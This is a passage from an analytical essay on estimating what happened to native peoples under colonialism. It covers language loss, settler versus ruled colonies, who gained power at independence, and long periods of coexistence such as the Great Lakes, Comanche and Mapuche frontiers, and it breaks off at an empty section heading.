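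Most of this fall in the number of languages cannot simply be counted in a colonial base rate. Max Planck Society's *The lost golden age of language diversity* (2026) puts the peak between 1,000 and 3,000 years ago and the start of the decline well before European expansion. Smithsonian Magazine notes that the study does not identify the empires or events responsible. Some old languages also changed into new ones while the community continued, as when Latin became French and Spanish. But the simulation casts doubt on any count that assumes there were about as many peoples at contact as there are languages now, including the rough estimate that one people in ten was destroyed. If thousands more languages were still spoken in 1492, the true share could be much higher.

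### Regional differences

Language loss varies widely by region. Seifart et al. cite loss rates since 1950 of 75% in the United States, Canada and Australia, and below 10% in sub-Saharan Africa, where "loss" includes languages that only old people still speak. Simons and Lewis rank 22 world regions by the share of living languages that are in trouble or dying. The four regions with the lowest shares are all in sub-Saharan Africa, and the two with the highest are North America and Australia/New Zealand.

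Starting the count in 1950 understates the contrast, because many Australian and American languages had already died. Australia had more than 250 Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander languages in 1788, and only about a dozen still have speakers in every generation. The start date distorts the Caribbean's record even more. Colonisation ended almost all of the region's indigenous languages, but it ranks as the ninth-safest because the count leaves out early losses such as Taíno. Most languages spoken there in 1950 were European languages or creoles that developed largely among enslaved Africans.

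In sub-Saharan Africa, few Europeans settled and most people kept their own language at home, even where they learned English or French at school. But some African languages are dying, often because their speakers are adopting another African language, and it would be a mistake to record these cases as the result of European contact. Bromham and colleagues found that African languages were more endangered where there was more pasture or cropland, which may reflect hunter-gatherers taking up the languages of neighbouring herders and farmers.

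New Guinea's languages are less secure than their diversity suggests. *The collapse of the 'Tower of Babel'* (Criado, 2026) reports that Papua New Guinea has about 840 languages for some 12 million people. WACC's *Language loss and AI* lists 312 of the country's languages as endangered, or 37% if both figures are right. A study that tested 6,190 Papua New Guinean students found that 58% were fluent in an indigenous language, compared with 91% of their parents. The country has been independent since 1975, so most of this change has happened under its own government.

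### The delay between conquest and language death

A language usually outlasts its speakers' political independence by generations. Lewis and Simons describe a sequence in which people first stop using the language in certain settings, such as work or school. Parents may then decide that another language will be more useful to their children, and the number of speakers begins to fall only then.

The last stage alone takes a lifetime. Suppose that all parents in a community stop speaking their language to their children in 1900. The youngest fluent speakers are ten years old then, and a few of them live to be ninety, so the language becomes dormant around 1980. A census in 1950 would still have found many speakers, all aged sixty or older.

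Bromham and colleagues borrow the biological term "extinction debt" for such losses, which are already on their way but do not yet show in the count. They combined data on which generations speak each of 6,511 languages with the age structure of populations to project how many languages would still have first-language speakers. About 5% have none now, and without efforts to revive transmission, at least 1,500, or 23%, will have none by 2100. The projection is cautious because it assumes that every language children now learn reliably will stay safe.

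The study also tested 51 possible predictors of endangerment. Languages were more endangered in countries with more years of schooling and in areas with more roads, which may draw people to towns and bring outsiders in. Languages that bordered many others were less endangered, probably because people in such places often speak several languages without giving up their own. This supports treating contact and domination as separate conditions in a count.

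The model explains only 34% of the variation in endangerment, and its schooling figures are national averages. It also has no data on massacres, past epidemics or the removal of children, so some of the damage attributed to roads and schools may come from these events. In Australia, such events have had lasting effects on people's ability to pass on their languages, according to a University of Queensland release (2021). Current policy also differs between countries. In the same release, the linguist Felicity Meakins says Australia spends $20.89 a year on indigenous languages per Indigenous person, compared with $69.30 in Canada and $296.44 in New Zealand.

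A count of language loss taken at independence would miss more of the loss in some countries than in others. By common estimates, about 60% of Mexicans still spoke an indigenous language in 1821, when three centuries of Spanish rule ended. By 2015 the share had fallen to 6.6%, although the number of speakers had roughly doubled, from under four million to 7.4 million, because the whole population grew so much. In Ireland, most of the shift to English came before independence. England completed its conquest in 1603, but Irish remained widespread until the nineteenth century, when English-language schooling, famine and emigration sharply reduced its use. By 1851, seventy years before independence, only 23% of the population spoke it.

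A later cutoff includes more of the loss but makes it harder to say who caused it. WACC reports that Indonesia has 425 endangered languages, more than any other country, and blames the national policy of using only Indonesian in schools and government. The number is high partly because Indonesia has more than 700 languages. Indonesian is replacing the endangered ones, while Dutch never became the everyday language of most people there. Independent governments chose the language policy, although Dutch rule created the borders it applies within.

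### Peoples and languages that separate

The Irish were largely assimilated if survival is measured by language. In the 2022 census, 40% of people in Ireland said they could speak Irish, but fewer than 72,000 (under 2% of the population) spoke it every day outside school. Yet the Irish have had their own state for over a century, which makes them one of the clearest cases of survival when the measure is identity or self-government.

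In Paraguay, by contrast, most people speak Guaraní, an indigenous language that is official alongside Spanish, but only about 2% identify as indigenous. Many speakers have some Guaraní ancestry but regard themselves simply as Paraguayans. A count of languages would therefore show the Guaraní as a striking success, even though a count of peoples would show them as a small minority, many of them poor and short of land.

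Revival creates a different problem, because an outcome that looked final can change. The Wampanoag of Massachusetts lost their last fluent speakers in the nineteenth century. In 1993 Jessie Little Doe Baird, a Wampanoag linguist, began working with others to reconstruct the language from documents including a 1663 Bible translation and letters and deeds in Wampanoag. Her daughter grew up as its first native speaker in more than a century. A count made in 1990 would have classed the language as dead, and many would have taken that as evidence that the Wampanoag had not survived as a people, although they still lived in Massachusetts.

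About 90% of Māori schoolchildren spoke Māori in 1913, more than seventy years after Britain took sovereignty over New Zealand, but fewer than 5% did by 1975. Families had moved to the cities, and schools had long discouraged or punished speaking it. In 1982, Māori communities opened preschools where children heard only Māori, and by the 2023 census, 213,849 people could hold an everyday conversation in the language.

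Lewis and Simons use a second set of labels for languages being revived, because the usual scale would misclassify them. They grade a declining language by the youngest generation that speaks it well, and a reviving one by the oldest generation that learned it at home. If children are fluent but their grandparents are not, the language is recovering, although it may have as few speakers as a language about to vanish.

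### Whether assimilation counts as destruction

Raphael Lemkin, the Polish-Jewish lawyer who coined the word "genocide" in 1944, used it to mean the destruction of a group as a group, which could include banning its language, closing its institutions and imposing the oppressor's way of life, as well as killing its members. An early draft of the UN Genocide Convention included cultural genocide, but in October 1948 a committee of the General Assembly voted 25 to 16 to leave it out. Some delegates thought it was too vague or a matter for human rights law, and some feared that minorities would use it to resist ordinary assimilation. The final text kept one related act, forcibly transferring children from one group to another.

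Forced schooling is the hardest case to classify. Canada took more than 150,000 indigenous children into residential schools, where staff often punished them for speaking their own languages. In 2015 Canada's Truth and Reconciliation Commission called the system cultural genocide. The schools aimed to end indigenous peoples as distinct communities while keeping the children alive. Counting their graduates simply as survivors therefore means recording the policy's success as a good outcome for the peoples it was meant to end.

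Treating every loss of language as destruction is an equally serious mistake, because it would mean counting the Irish as destroyed, along with most Mexicans who identify as indigenous. The people who wrote to Ethnologue made much the same objection. Lemkin also accepted that cultures change gradually by borrowing from one another, without anyone destroying them.

A count of outcomes can leave aside the part of the dispute that is about blame. Genocide requires intent, but a language is lost whether teachers beat children for speaking it or parents give it up so that their children can find work. The line between force and choice is often unclear anyway, since parents who were beaten at school have a strong reason to spare their children. For the count, it is more useful to ask whether a community that sees itself as one people still exists. Losing its language is a grave loss for such a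 community but does not end it, whereas merging into another people does.

Whether language loss counts as the end of a people changes the result considerably. The next table starts from the earlier middle estimate that about 800 of an assumed 7,500 peoples ended as communities. It then adds the 337 communities whose languages are dormant and the roughly 1,200 further languages that Bromham and colleagues expect to lose their last first-language speakers by 2100.

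| What counts as destruction | Share of peoples destroyed |
|---|---|
| No living descendants | Unknown, but well below 11% |
| No surviving community | 11% |
| No surviving community, or no fluent speakers today | 15% |
| No surviving community, or no first-language speakers by 2100 | 31% |

These figures are rough because they count each language as one people and include some languages whose speakers switched to a neighbour's language without any colonial contact. The last row also doesn't allow for people reviving a language in the meantime, as the Wampanoag did.

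## Settler colonies and colonies of rule as separate outcomes

The gap in language loss between Australia and sub-Saharan Africa reflects different kinds of colony. In a settler colony such as Australia, immigrants and their descendants became the majority. In a colony of rule such as Nigeria, a small foreign minority governed a large native population. Native peoples fared so differently in the two kinds of colony that an average rate for both can mislead about either.

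### Curtin's types of colony

Curtin classifies European expansion mainly by how many Europeans stayed. "True colonization", which produces a settler colony, happened in the United States and Canada, where immigrants pushed Native Americans aside until they were a small minority. A colony of rule, which Curtin calls a territorial empire, had hardly any Europeans apart from soldiers and officials, as in British India and Nigeria. A plural society falls between the two, with a substantial minority of settlers living alongside native communities, as in South Africa, Algeria, Peru and Guatemala. Curtin puts the boundary between a territorial empire and a plural society at roughly 5% settlers.

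Before about 1800, Europeans outside the Americas usually built trading-post empires, in which they seized ports or forts to protect their commerce and seldom tried to govern the land behind them. The Portuguese held Goa and Macau this way, and the Dutch held Batavia (now Jakarta). French, English and Russian fur traders built similar networks overland in North America and Siberia. These posts did not threaten the major Asian powers at the time, although territorial empires later grew out of several posts.

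Plantation colonies such as Jamaica fit the scheme badly. Europeans were a small minority there, as in a colony of rule, but most of the people they ruled were enslaved Africans rather than the island's indigenous people.

A colony could also change type. Quebec began as a base for the fur trade, and no more than 10,000 people came from France before Britain took it in 1763. But the settlers included women and the climate was healthy for Europeans, so their numbers grew quickly, and French Canadians now number over five million. By Curtin's figures, whites and mestizos made up about 1.4% of central Mexico's population in 1570 and 17% in 1700. Curtin attributes this change from territorial empire to plural society mostly to local population growth and only partly to immigration from Spain.

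About half of that rise came from the decline in the Indian population. If it had stayed at four million, whites and mestizos would have made up only 9% of the total in 1700. If 10,000 settlers live among 990,000 native people, they are 1% of the population. If an epidemic then kills 90% of the natives and none of the settlers, the settlers' share rises to 9%, and the colony crosses Curtin's line without further immigration. A colony's type is therefore partly a result of what happened to its native people, so it cannot simply be used to explain what happened to them.

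### Land, labour and elimination

The best-known theory explains the difference by what colonisers wanted. Wolfe (2006), in *Settler colonialism and the elimination of the native*, argued that settlers seek to dissolve native societies and build a new one on their land. Other colonisers mainly wanted native people's labour and so needed them to stay. Wolfe distinguished "elimination" from genocide, and it can include confining people to reserves or absorbing them into settler society, as well as killing them. Many peoples that a count would class as assimilated or subjugated are therefore targets of elimination in Wolfe's terms.

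Critics point out that many settlers depended on native workers. In *Settler colonial studies*, Schayegh (2024) describes how the authorities in Kenya used Kikuyu and other African leaders to make their own people work for the settler state. In Palestine before 1948, large Jewish farms employed tens of thousands of Palestinians because they were cheaper than Jewish workers, a practice labour Zionists opposed. Even in Australia, Wolfe's main model, Aboriginal stockmen worked on cattle stations, and the Gurindji went on strike for equal pay in 1966. In Verso's *Forum on Patrick Wolfe*, the historian Robin Kelley objects that settlers in Africa wanted both land and labour. Wolfe himself wrote in *The Settler Complex* of settlers' dependence on the work of others, and noted that the land they seized had often already been improved by its owners.

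Englert (2020), in *Settlers, workers, and the logic of accumulation by dispossession*, argues that settler colonies both exploited and eliminated native people, sometimes switching from one to the other, and that all of them took native people's property. Settler workers had their own reasons to support this. In *What is at Stake in the Study of Settler Colonialism?* (2020), a summary of the argument published by Developing Economics, Englert writes that settler labour movements fought for more exclusion of native people far more often than they fought to end colonial relations.

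Colonies of rule could also be extremely deadly. Several hundred thousand people, and perhaps millions, died in the Congo Free State, where King Leopold II's agents and concession companies used violence to force people to work. As Schayegh argues, a regime that exploits people's bodies may treat them as expendable. Wolfe's contrast is useful as a tendency, since employers had some reason to keep a large workforce alive, but it does not mean that few people died wherever colonisers wanted labour.

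The definition of a settler colony poses a more basic problem for a base rate. According to Schayegh, Wolfe and many others in the field include in principle only places where settlers became the majority and gained independence. Wolfe therefore classed South Africa as a colony with settlers, not a settler colony. Of 243 articles in the field's main journal between 2011 and 2021, 84% were about the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand or Israel and Palestine, and only nine were solely about Algeria. If a case counts only when settlers became the majority, native people will be a minority in every case by definition. To measure how often settler projects succeeded, the sample must also include those that failed, such as the ones in Algeria and Angola.

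### The European share of colonial populations

Easterly and Levine (2016), in *The European Origins of Economic Development*, measured settlement directly to test whether countries where more Europeans settled in colonial times are richer today. For each country, they looked for the European share of the population at least a century after first contact and at least 50 years before independence. By then a colony would have taken shape, but its later success would not yet have attracted more immigrants.

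In an earlier version of the paper, Easterly and Levine (2012) say they compiled the data from 46 main sources, including histories, atlases and censuses. They tried to count only permanent settlers from Europe and leave out officials and merchants on temporary postings. If they found no mention of settlers in a country, they recorded a share of zero.

The dates and quality of the figures vary widely. The first American figure is from 1790, after independence, and several African countries have no figures before 1950. Some of the early figures for Argentina cover only the area around Buenos Aires. In El Salvador, the same source put the European share at 48% in 1796 and 3% in 1807, apparently because the meaning of "white" had changed, so Easterly and Levine left out the higher figure. The data are good enough to distinguish India from Australia, but not to determine whether settlers made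 up 4% or 6% of a colony's population.

| European share of colonial population | Countries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Under 0.5% | 69 | India, Nigeria, Indonesia |
| 0.5% to 4.5% | 20 | Peru, Haiti, Zimbabwe |
| 4.5% to 12.5% | 22 | Mexico, Algeria, South Africa, Jamaica |
| 12.5% or more | 13 | Australia, United States, Argentina, Barbados |

The average settler share across the 124 countries is 7%, but the median is zero, and only eight countries have a share between 6.5% and 8.5%. Between 28 and 35 countries pass Curtin's 5% line (the published groupings do not allow an exact count). Easterly and Levine use 12.5% as their benchmark for a settler colony because few countries exceed it. The 69 countries with almost no settlers include some that Europeans never colonised, such as Japan and Nepal.

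Descendants of the earlier inhabitants are still the majority in nearly all of those 69 countries. Singapore and some Gulf states, which have had heavy immigration, are among the exceptions. Native people are not the majority in any of the 13 countries above 12.5%, unless people of mixed descent count as native. Pooling the two groups would give a native-majority rate of about 80%, which is too low for countries like India and far too high for countries like Australia.

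For countries in the middle of the range, the European share is a much weaker guide to what happened to native people. Europeans made up between 2.5% and 4.5% of the population in Peru, Haiti and Zimbabwe. Africans are the overwhelming majority in Zimbabwe, and millions of Peruvians speak Quechua, an indigenous language, but the Taíno community in Haiti did not survive. Five of the 13 countries with a European share above 12.5% are small Caribbean islands where most people descend from enslaved Africans. A classification of outcomes for native people needs their share of the population as well as the European share.

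Easterly and Levine also tested what determined where Europeans settled. Europeans made up a larger share of the population where the native population had been sparse in 1500, where Old World diseases caused mass deaths, and farther from the equator. Together these three factors accounted for 54% of the variation in that share between countries. All three favoured settlement in Australia and Canada, while most of Asia was densely populated, had some immunity to these diseases, and lay in or near the tropics. The disease measure is crude because it only separates the Americas and Oceania from everywhere else, so it could also reflect other effects of isolation.

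Population density, latitude and isolation from Old World diseases are more useful for a forecast than the settler share of the population, because they were fixed before contact. A reference class built from them would not depend on how many native people later died.

Easterly and Levine's main finding is that countries with more colonial settlers are richer today, and they attribute 40% of present development outside Europe to colonial settlement. We can learn little from this about how native peoples fared. Easterly and Levine caution that income per person does not measure the welfare effects of colonisation. Australia's average income, for example, is mostly that of immigrants and their descendants.

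### Australia, Algeria, India and Peru

These four countries are all former colonies that are now independent, so they have the same outcome in a list of present-day countries, even though the positions of their native peoples are very different.

| | Australia | Algeria | India | Peru |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of colony | Settler colony | Plural society | Colony of rule | Colony of rule, later a plural society |
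| European share in colonial times | Over 12.5% | 8.5% to 10.5% | Under 0.5% | 2.5% to 4.5% |
| Native share today | About 4% | Nearly all | Nearly all | About a quarter by identity |
| Main languages | English | Arabic and Berber | Hindi, Bengali and many others | Spanish, with a large Quechua minority |
| Who took power at independence | Settlers | Native majority | Native majority | Descendants of Spanish settlers |

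Algeria shows that a high native share of the population does not imply low mortality. Schayegh describes the French conquest after 1830 as structurally, though perhaps not intentionally, genocidal. The Muslim population recovered and grew, and by the 1950s it outnumbered the roughly one million Europeans by about nine to one. During the war of independence (1954–1962), France imprisoned some two million peasants in camps. Most of the Europeans left in 1962, although an observer in 1950 would have seen a large, long-established settler society with little sign that it would soon be gone.

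Peru's category depends on whether people of mixed descent are counted as native. About 60% of Peruvians call themselves mestizo, so native people are a minority if mestizos are excluded and a large majority if they are included. Some scholars think Peru and its neighbours do not belong in a single category. Carleton College's *Settler Colonialism* argues that in Latin America, taking land and extracting wealth worked together.

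Native people's loss of land does not follow their population share exactly. British settlers in Australia treated the continent as if nobody owned it, and the High Court did not recognise native title until 1992. Aboriginal people now have some legal rights over about half of the country, but much of this land is remote and many of the rights are shared with ranchers. In Algeria, a native majority lost much of the best farmland to settlers, who held about 2.7 million hectares by the 1950s. The new state took over the settlers' farms after independence. Large estates held most of Peru's farmland until a land reform in 1969, almost a century and a half after Spanish rule ended. Europeans owned little farmland in India apart from plantations, although Britain taxed the land and changed who had legal title to it.

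Language loss follows settlement more closely. Only about one in ten Aboriginal Australians speaks an indigenous language at home, and about one in seven Peruvians grew up speaking Quechua. English in India and French in Algeria became important in government and education but did not replace most people's home languages. Arabic, Algeria's main language, arrived through an earlier conquest by Muslim armies in the seventh century and gradually displaced Berber in much of the country.

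### Who became independent

The four countries all became independent, but they differ most in who gained power. In Australia and Peru, power passed from Europe to settlers or their descendants, and native people remained subjects of a government they did not control. Australia's 1901 constitution excluded Aboriginal people from official population counts until 1967. The Peruvian republic collected a special tax from Indians until 1854, and literacy rules kept many Quechua speakers from voting until the 1979 constitution.

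The usual way of coding independence can reverse the ranking of countries by native self-government. One of Easterly and Levine's variables is the share of years from 1776 to 2000 in which a country was independent. The United States scores 100%, Peru 80%, Australia 44% and India 24%. This is a reasonable way to study how long a state has had to develop its own institutions. It would be a very poor measure of native self-government, because Indians have governed India since 1947 and Native Americans have never governed the United States.

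Settler independence sometimes made things worse for native peoples. Curtin estimates that Europeans actually governed less than a quarter of the Americas in 1800, shortly before most of the mainland colonies broke away. Independent states then conquered much of the rest. The Mapuche kept Spain out of most of their territory in what is now southern Chile for over two centuries, but independent Chile had conquered it by 1883. European governments could also restrain settlers a little. Schayegh notes that British humanitarians pressed for the protection of Aboriginal people in the 1830s and 1840s, and that French settlers in Algeria resisted even timid reforms from Paris.

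The following table recodes eight countries by who gained power.

| Country | First independence | Who took power | Government by the native majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1783 | Settlers | None |
| Haiti | 1804 | Formerly enslaved people and their descendants | None, as the Taíno community had ended |
| Peru | 1821 | Descendants of Spanish settlers | Depends on whether mestizos count |
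| Australia | 1901 | Settlers | None |
| South Africa | 1910 | Settlers | From 1994 |
| India | 1947 | Indians | From 1947 |
| Algeria | 1962 | Algerian Muslims | From 1962 |
| Zimbabwe | 1965 (unrecognised) | Settlers | From 1980 |

All eight countries are independent today, but native people took power at the first independence in only two. Native majorities now govern four, or five if Peru's mestizos count as native. These fractions are not base rates, because the countries were picked to cover different situations.

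Becker's list of former colonies allows a rougher but broader estimate. Of its 128 countries, 124 had inhabitants before Europeans arrived. In the 35 countries of the Americas, power passed to settlers, to people of mixed descent or to the descendants of people whom Europeans had brought there. Settlers also took power in Australia, New Zealand and South Africa. That leaves at most 86 countries (69%) where native people could have gained power at independence. If any independent government counts, the figure is 100%. Counting mestizos as native would raise the 69% figure, while excluding disputed cases such as Singapore and Israel would lower it slightly.

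The same correction applies to Liberia, the only state that survived in the earlier sample of West African states. Descendants of its Black American settlers dominated its government until a coup in 1980. If only states native to the region count, the sample's survival rate in 1914 falls from 4% to zero.

Even a native majority can rule over native minorities. Naga leaders in the hills of north-eastern India declared independence on 14 August 1947, the day before India's, but India did not recognise it and later sent in troops. In a count by country, India's native people regained self-government in 1947, but a count by people would separately include the Nagas, who passed from British to Indian rule.

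## Histories of long coexistence before colonial domination

The kingdom of Benin began trading with the Portuguese around 1486 and kept its independence until 1897. A table of outcomes lists it as a conquered state and omits the roughly four centuries between first trade and conquest. Historians who follow one region through time can show how long the weaker side governed itself and what finally changed.

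### The middle ground around the Great Lakes

*The Middle Ground* (White 1991), which covers the years 1650 to 1815, describes how French colonists and the native peoples around the Great Lakes built a common set of customs. White calls the native peoples Algonquians, after the language family to which most of them belonged. They lived in villages without a central state, and for most of this period neither they nor the Europeans had enough force to make the other obey. The French also needed the villagers for furs and military alliances, and the villagers needed the French for European goods and help in settling their quarrels.

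The customs grew out of what White calls creative misunderstandings. Each side appealed to what it took to be the other's values and often got them wrong, but a mistake could become a shared practice if both accepted it. The Algonquians called the French governor their father. The French expected children to obey their father, while the Algonquians expected a father to be generous and to make peace among his children. French governors had the most influence when they gave goods freely and mediated disputes, and they lost it when they used force.

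Killings required a similar compromise. French law required the killer's execution, while Algonquian custom allowed the killer's people to "cover the dead" with gifts. A practice developed in which villagers often surrendered the killer and the governor then pardoned him. The work was slow and expensive, and the French officer Louis Antoine de Bougainville complained of its "eternal little detail".

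Britain took over French Canada in 1763, and its commander, Jeffrey Amherst, cut back the gifts. The war associated with the Ottawa leader Pontiac led the British to restore much of the French system. The United States was harder to resist because its settlers wanted land and had less need of native allies or trading partners. After the War of 1812, the Algonquians could no longer count on British support. In White's account, the middle ground ended when Indians lost the power to force whites to seek accommodation with them.

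This accommodation lasted 165 years, but the starting date leaves out an earlier disaster. Many of the villagers were refugees from Iroquois attacks, which White regards as partly a product of European expansion. The French explorer Samuel de Champlain reached the Huron, who lived east of Lake Huron, in 1615. By 1650 the Iroquois, armed with guns from Dutch traders, had broken up the Huron confederacy. A count that began with Champlain's arrival would therefore include a confederacy that lasted only 35 years after contact.

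### Native power on the Arkansas and the southern plains

Farther west, colonists had to compromise more than their native neighbours. In *The Native Ground* (2006), the historian Kathleen DuVal argued that the Quapaws and Osages of the Arkansas River valley largely set the terms for the few French and Spanish colonists who lived among them. The colonists followed native rules on gifts, trade and alliances because they depended on their hosts for food and protection. American settlers began arriving in large numbers after 1815. The Quapaws met French explorers in 1673 and signed away their last land in Arkansas 151 years later, in 1824.

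The Comanches went from newcomers to the strongest power on the southern plains. The Spanish first recorded them in 1706, when they were acquiring the horses that spread from New Mexico after the Pueblo revolt of 1680. Hämäläinen (2021), in *The Kinetic Empires of Native American Nomads*, estimates that by 1763 they dominated about 250,000 square miles. They raided some Spanish settlements, traded with others, and collected gifts that amounted to tribute. Raiders usually left a ranch some horses so that the ranchers could raise more for them to steal. By the 1840s Comanche war parties reached the Mexican tropics, a thousand miles south of the centre of their territory.

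Spanish officials regarded the Comanches as part of their empire after making peace with them in 1786, but in practice Spain was giving them presents to keep the peace. The Comanches thought the Spaniards had accepted Comanche customs by giving these presents.

Drought, disease and the overhunting of bison broke Comanche power in the late 1840s, just as the United States was taking northern Mexico. The Comanches recovered after the American Civil War and resumed raiding across Texas. The US Army then attacked their winter camps, killed their horses and burned their food, while professional hunters destroyed the bison herds. By 1875, 169 years after the Comanches first appeared in Spanish records, nearly all the survivors were living on a reservation.

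Whether this was an empire is debatable. The Comanches had no capital or bureaucracy, and Hämäläinen uses "kinetic empire" to mean a power that sought access to resources rather than direct rule over territory. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books, who grew up in former Comanche country, was taken aback by Hämäläinen's claims for Comanche power but said they were not necessarily wrong. The label doesn't affect the dates, because the Comanches governed themselves until the 1870s either way.

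### The Mapuche frontier

The Mapuche of southern Chile held out longer than any of these peoples. Spanish forces invaded their land south of the Bío Bío River in 1550 and founded several towns there. In 1598 the Mapuche began an uprising that drove the Spaniards out of most of the region. Spain responded in 1602 by creating a standing army of 1,500 professional soldiers for Chile, funded from Peru, but did not reconquer the territory.

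The Spanish and the Mapuche increasingly dealt with each other through *parlamentos*, large public assemblies where their leaders argued and made agreements. *The Hispanic-Mapuche Parlamentos* (Zavala, Dillehay and Payàs, 2020) traces these meetings to both European treaty-making and the *coyagtun*, a Mapuche assembly with speeches, sacrifices and feasting. The first documented *parlamentos* took place in 1593. Most agreements held for only a few months or years, so the two sides had to keep meeting.

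Spain recognised the Mapuche as an independent people at Quillín in 1641 and accepted the Bío Bío River as its southern frontier, according to Americas Quarterly. The king ratified the agreement two years later. Both sides continued raiding, and the Mapuche attacked in force in 1655, but the frontier remained roughly in place until Chile became independent.

Historians disagree about what Spain had recognised, because Mapuche leaders also swore allegiance to the king. A researcher could therefore code the Mapuche as vassals because of the oath or as independent because they continued to govern themselves. *New Fantasies and Mistakes in the History of the Araucanía* criticises four studies for stressing Mapuche independence over the mixed society that developed along the frontier. This is a fair warning against treating Mapuche and colonial societies as isolated from each other, but people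 can trade, intermarry and borrow customs without giving up self-government.

After independence in 1818, Chile's leaders wanted the state to have authority over all the land it claimed. Many Mapuche had fought on the royalist side, which made their autonomy look more dangerous. The Chilean army advanced into their territory in stages from 1861 and completed the conquest in 1883, 333 years after the first Spanish invasion.

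This record applies only to the Mapuche south of the river, since those to the north came under Spanish rule in the sixteenth century. It was also interrupted, because Spain held towns in the south for much of the period before 1598.

In all four of these American cases, settler republics ended native self-rule, although empires had made the first contacts. The change of government in Washington, Mexico City or Santiago mattered less by itself than the growth of a settler population that wanted the land and of a state that could take it.

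### European ports in Asia and Africa

Curtin warns against reading recent European dominance back into earlier centuries. In many places, foreign merchants settled with the permission of local rulers, who could withdraw it. Japan confined Dutch traders to a small island in Nagasaki harbour from 1641. A Mughal army expelled the Portuguese from the Bengal port of Hooghly in 1632. The English East India Company went to war with the Mughal Empire in 1686, lost, and had to ask the emperor's pardon and pay a fine.

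European titles suggested far more control than Europeans had. In the early 1500s, King Manoel I of Portugal claimed to be lord of the conquest, navigation and commerce of Ethiopia, Arabia, Persia and India, though hardly anyone in those places had heard of Portugal. Curtin interprets the title as a warning to other Europeans to keep out of Asian trade. Even in 1800, Dutch rule in Java was weak and covered only the western three-quarters of the island.

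The political scientist J. C. Sharman took this argument further in *Empires of the Weak* (2019), arguing that Europeans had no general military superiority over the major powers of Asia and Africa between 1500 and 1800. The large, drilled armies that fought Europe's wars seldom went overseas. Trading companies and small bands of adventurers carried out most of the expansion, and they relied on local allies and deferred to strong rulers. The Mughals and other land empires tolerated the Europeans partly because these empires cared far more about land and its taxes than about controlling the sea.

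Hoffman gives armed force a larger role in this period. The Portuguese took the port of Malacca in 1511 although its defenders outnumbered them nearly twenty to one. They then built a European-style fortress there, and in 1568 the garrison and its allies held out against a besieging force ten times their size. With armed ships and forts, the Portuguese could prey on merchant shipping and sell protection to Asian traders centuries before Europe industrialised.

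Hoffman also argues that European technology mattered despite the role of native allies. In the last campaign against Tenochtitlan, Cortés had 904 Europeans and about 75,000 native allies. Because they were so numerous, the allies did most of the fighting, but they had not been able to defeat the Mexica alone. Hoffman thinks they joined Cortés because his weapons and armed boats gave them a chance of winning. This is a good argument about Mexico, but it is less persuasive for places where Europeans had similar weapons and still remained on the coast for centuries.

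The disagreement is narrower on timing. Curtin, too, thinks that sea power let Europeans found trading-post empires while they were still weaker on land. Hoffman accepts that their technology had limits, and cites Portugal's failure to conquer the kingdom of Ndongo in Angola. Portugal did eventually capture Ndongo's last royal stronghold in 1671, about 150 years after the first Portuguese mission to Ndongo.

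European fleets could take a port quickly without gaining control of the country behind it. The sultan of Malacca lost his city two years after the first Portuguese visit, but his family founded a new state nearby at Johor. In Ceylon, the Portuguese and then the Dutch held much of the coast, while the inland kingdom of Kandy stayed independent until the British took it in 1815.

Sometimes the change from guest to ruler has no clear date. The East India Company won a decisive battle in Bengal in 1757, and in 1765 the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect the province's taxes. Curtin dates its role as revenue collector to 1772, when it took over the work directly. The Company was formally a Mughal official but kept the revenue. By 1805 it was the strongest territorial power in India.

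### Years from contact to the loss of self-rule

The following table compares twelve societies on the same scale. All the contacts are with Europeans, and the Comanche date is their first appearance in Spanish records. Some dates are approximate, and the Great Lakes dates are from White's book.

| Society | Contact | Loss of self-rule | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexica | 1519 | 1521 | 2 |
| Taíno of Hispaniola | 1492 | 1504 | 12 |
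| Aboriginal Tasmanians | 1803 | 1835 | 32 |
| Inca | 1532 | 1572 | 40 |
| Wampanoag | 1620 | 1676 | 56 |
| Quapaws | 1673 | 1824 | 151 |
| Great Lakes Algonquians | 1650 | 1815 | 165 |
| Comanches | 1706 | 1875 | 169 |
| Kandy | 1543 | 1815 | 272 |
| Mapuche south of the Bío Bío | 1550 | 1883 | 333 |
| Benin | 1486 | 1897 | 411 |
| Siam | 1511 | Not lost | – |

Eight of the twelve still governed themselves 50 years after contact, seven after 100 years, four after 200 and three after 300. Only Siam, now Thailand, has remained independent to the present.

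Different dates would change the length of coexistence in some of these cases. The Inca entry ends with the fall of Vilcabamba, a small successor state in the mountains. The empire itself lasted only a year after Francisco Pizarro's expedition reached it, until the Spaniards executed the emperor Atahualpa in 1533. The Quapaw entry would be 283 years if contact began when a Spanish expedition passed through the Arkansas valley in 1541, although it is uncertain whether the Quapaws lived there yet.

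The losses of self-rule in this table follow calendar dates more closely than the number of years since contact. Seven of the eleven came between 1815 and 1897, in societies whose contact with Europeans had begun anywhere from 1486 to 1803. In most of these cases, self-rule ended after the colonizers had become much stronger through industry, settlement or both, rather than eroding steadily from first contact.

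Benin and Portugal were not clearly unequal in 1486, so their meeting hardly qualifies as colonial contact. Counting from 1850 instead gives Benin 47 years before colonial domination, the Mapuche 33 and the Comanches 25. Sharman's argument supports a late starting date for most of Asia and Africa, while Hoffman's supports an earlier one for ports that European ships could reach. Three centuries of coexistence between near equals are weak evidence about what happens once one side is much more powerful.

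### Losses during coexistence

Critics say histories that stress native power can make colonisation look milder than it was. A people could govern itself for generations and still suffer heavy losses. Hämäläinen estimates that the Comanche population may have approached 40,000 in the late eighteenth century. By 1875 it was about 1,700, a fall of 96%. Three smallpox epidemics struck the Comanche between 1799 and 1816, while their power was still growing. In Chile, Spain allowed the enslavement of captured Mapuche for much of the seventeenth century.

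Native peoples also used their power against other native peoples. The Comanches drove Apache groups off the plains. By the 1830s they held perhaps 2,000 captives, mostly women and children, whom they put to work herding horses and preparing hides. Some captives later married into Comanche families.

The historian Gilles Havard makes a different objection. He argues that the French dominated the Great Lakes and used mediation to manipulate native peoples. White replies that the forms of mediation were largely native, and that the French gained influence through them only by giving goods and settling quarrels. The British experience supports White, because a power that dominated the region could have stopped the gifts in 1763 without having to bring them back.

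White answers the wider charge by saying that his book limits and complicates imperial power without denying it, and that it tells how the Algonquians lost as well as how they held their own. Hämäläinen likewise covers the Comanches' starvation and move to the reservation. These are reasonable replies, since neither historian hides the ending. But a reader who takes only the length of self-rule from their books will miss most of the deaths, and population figures alone don't show the long periods when Europeans had to bargain.

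### Possibility and frequency

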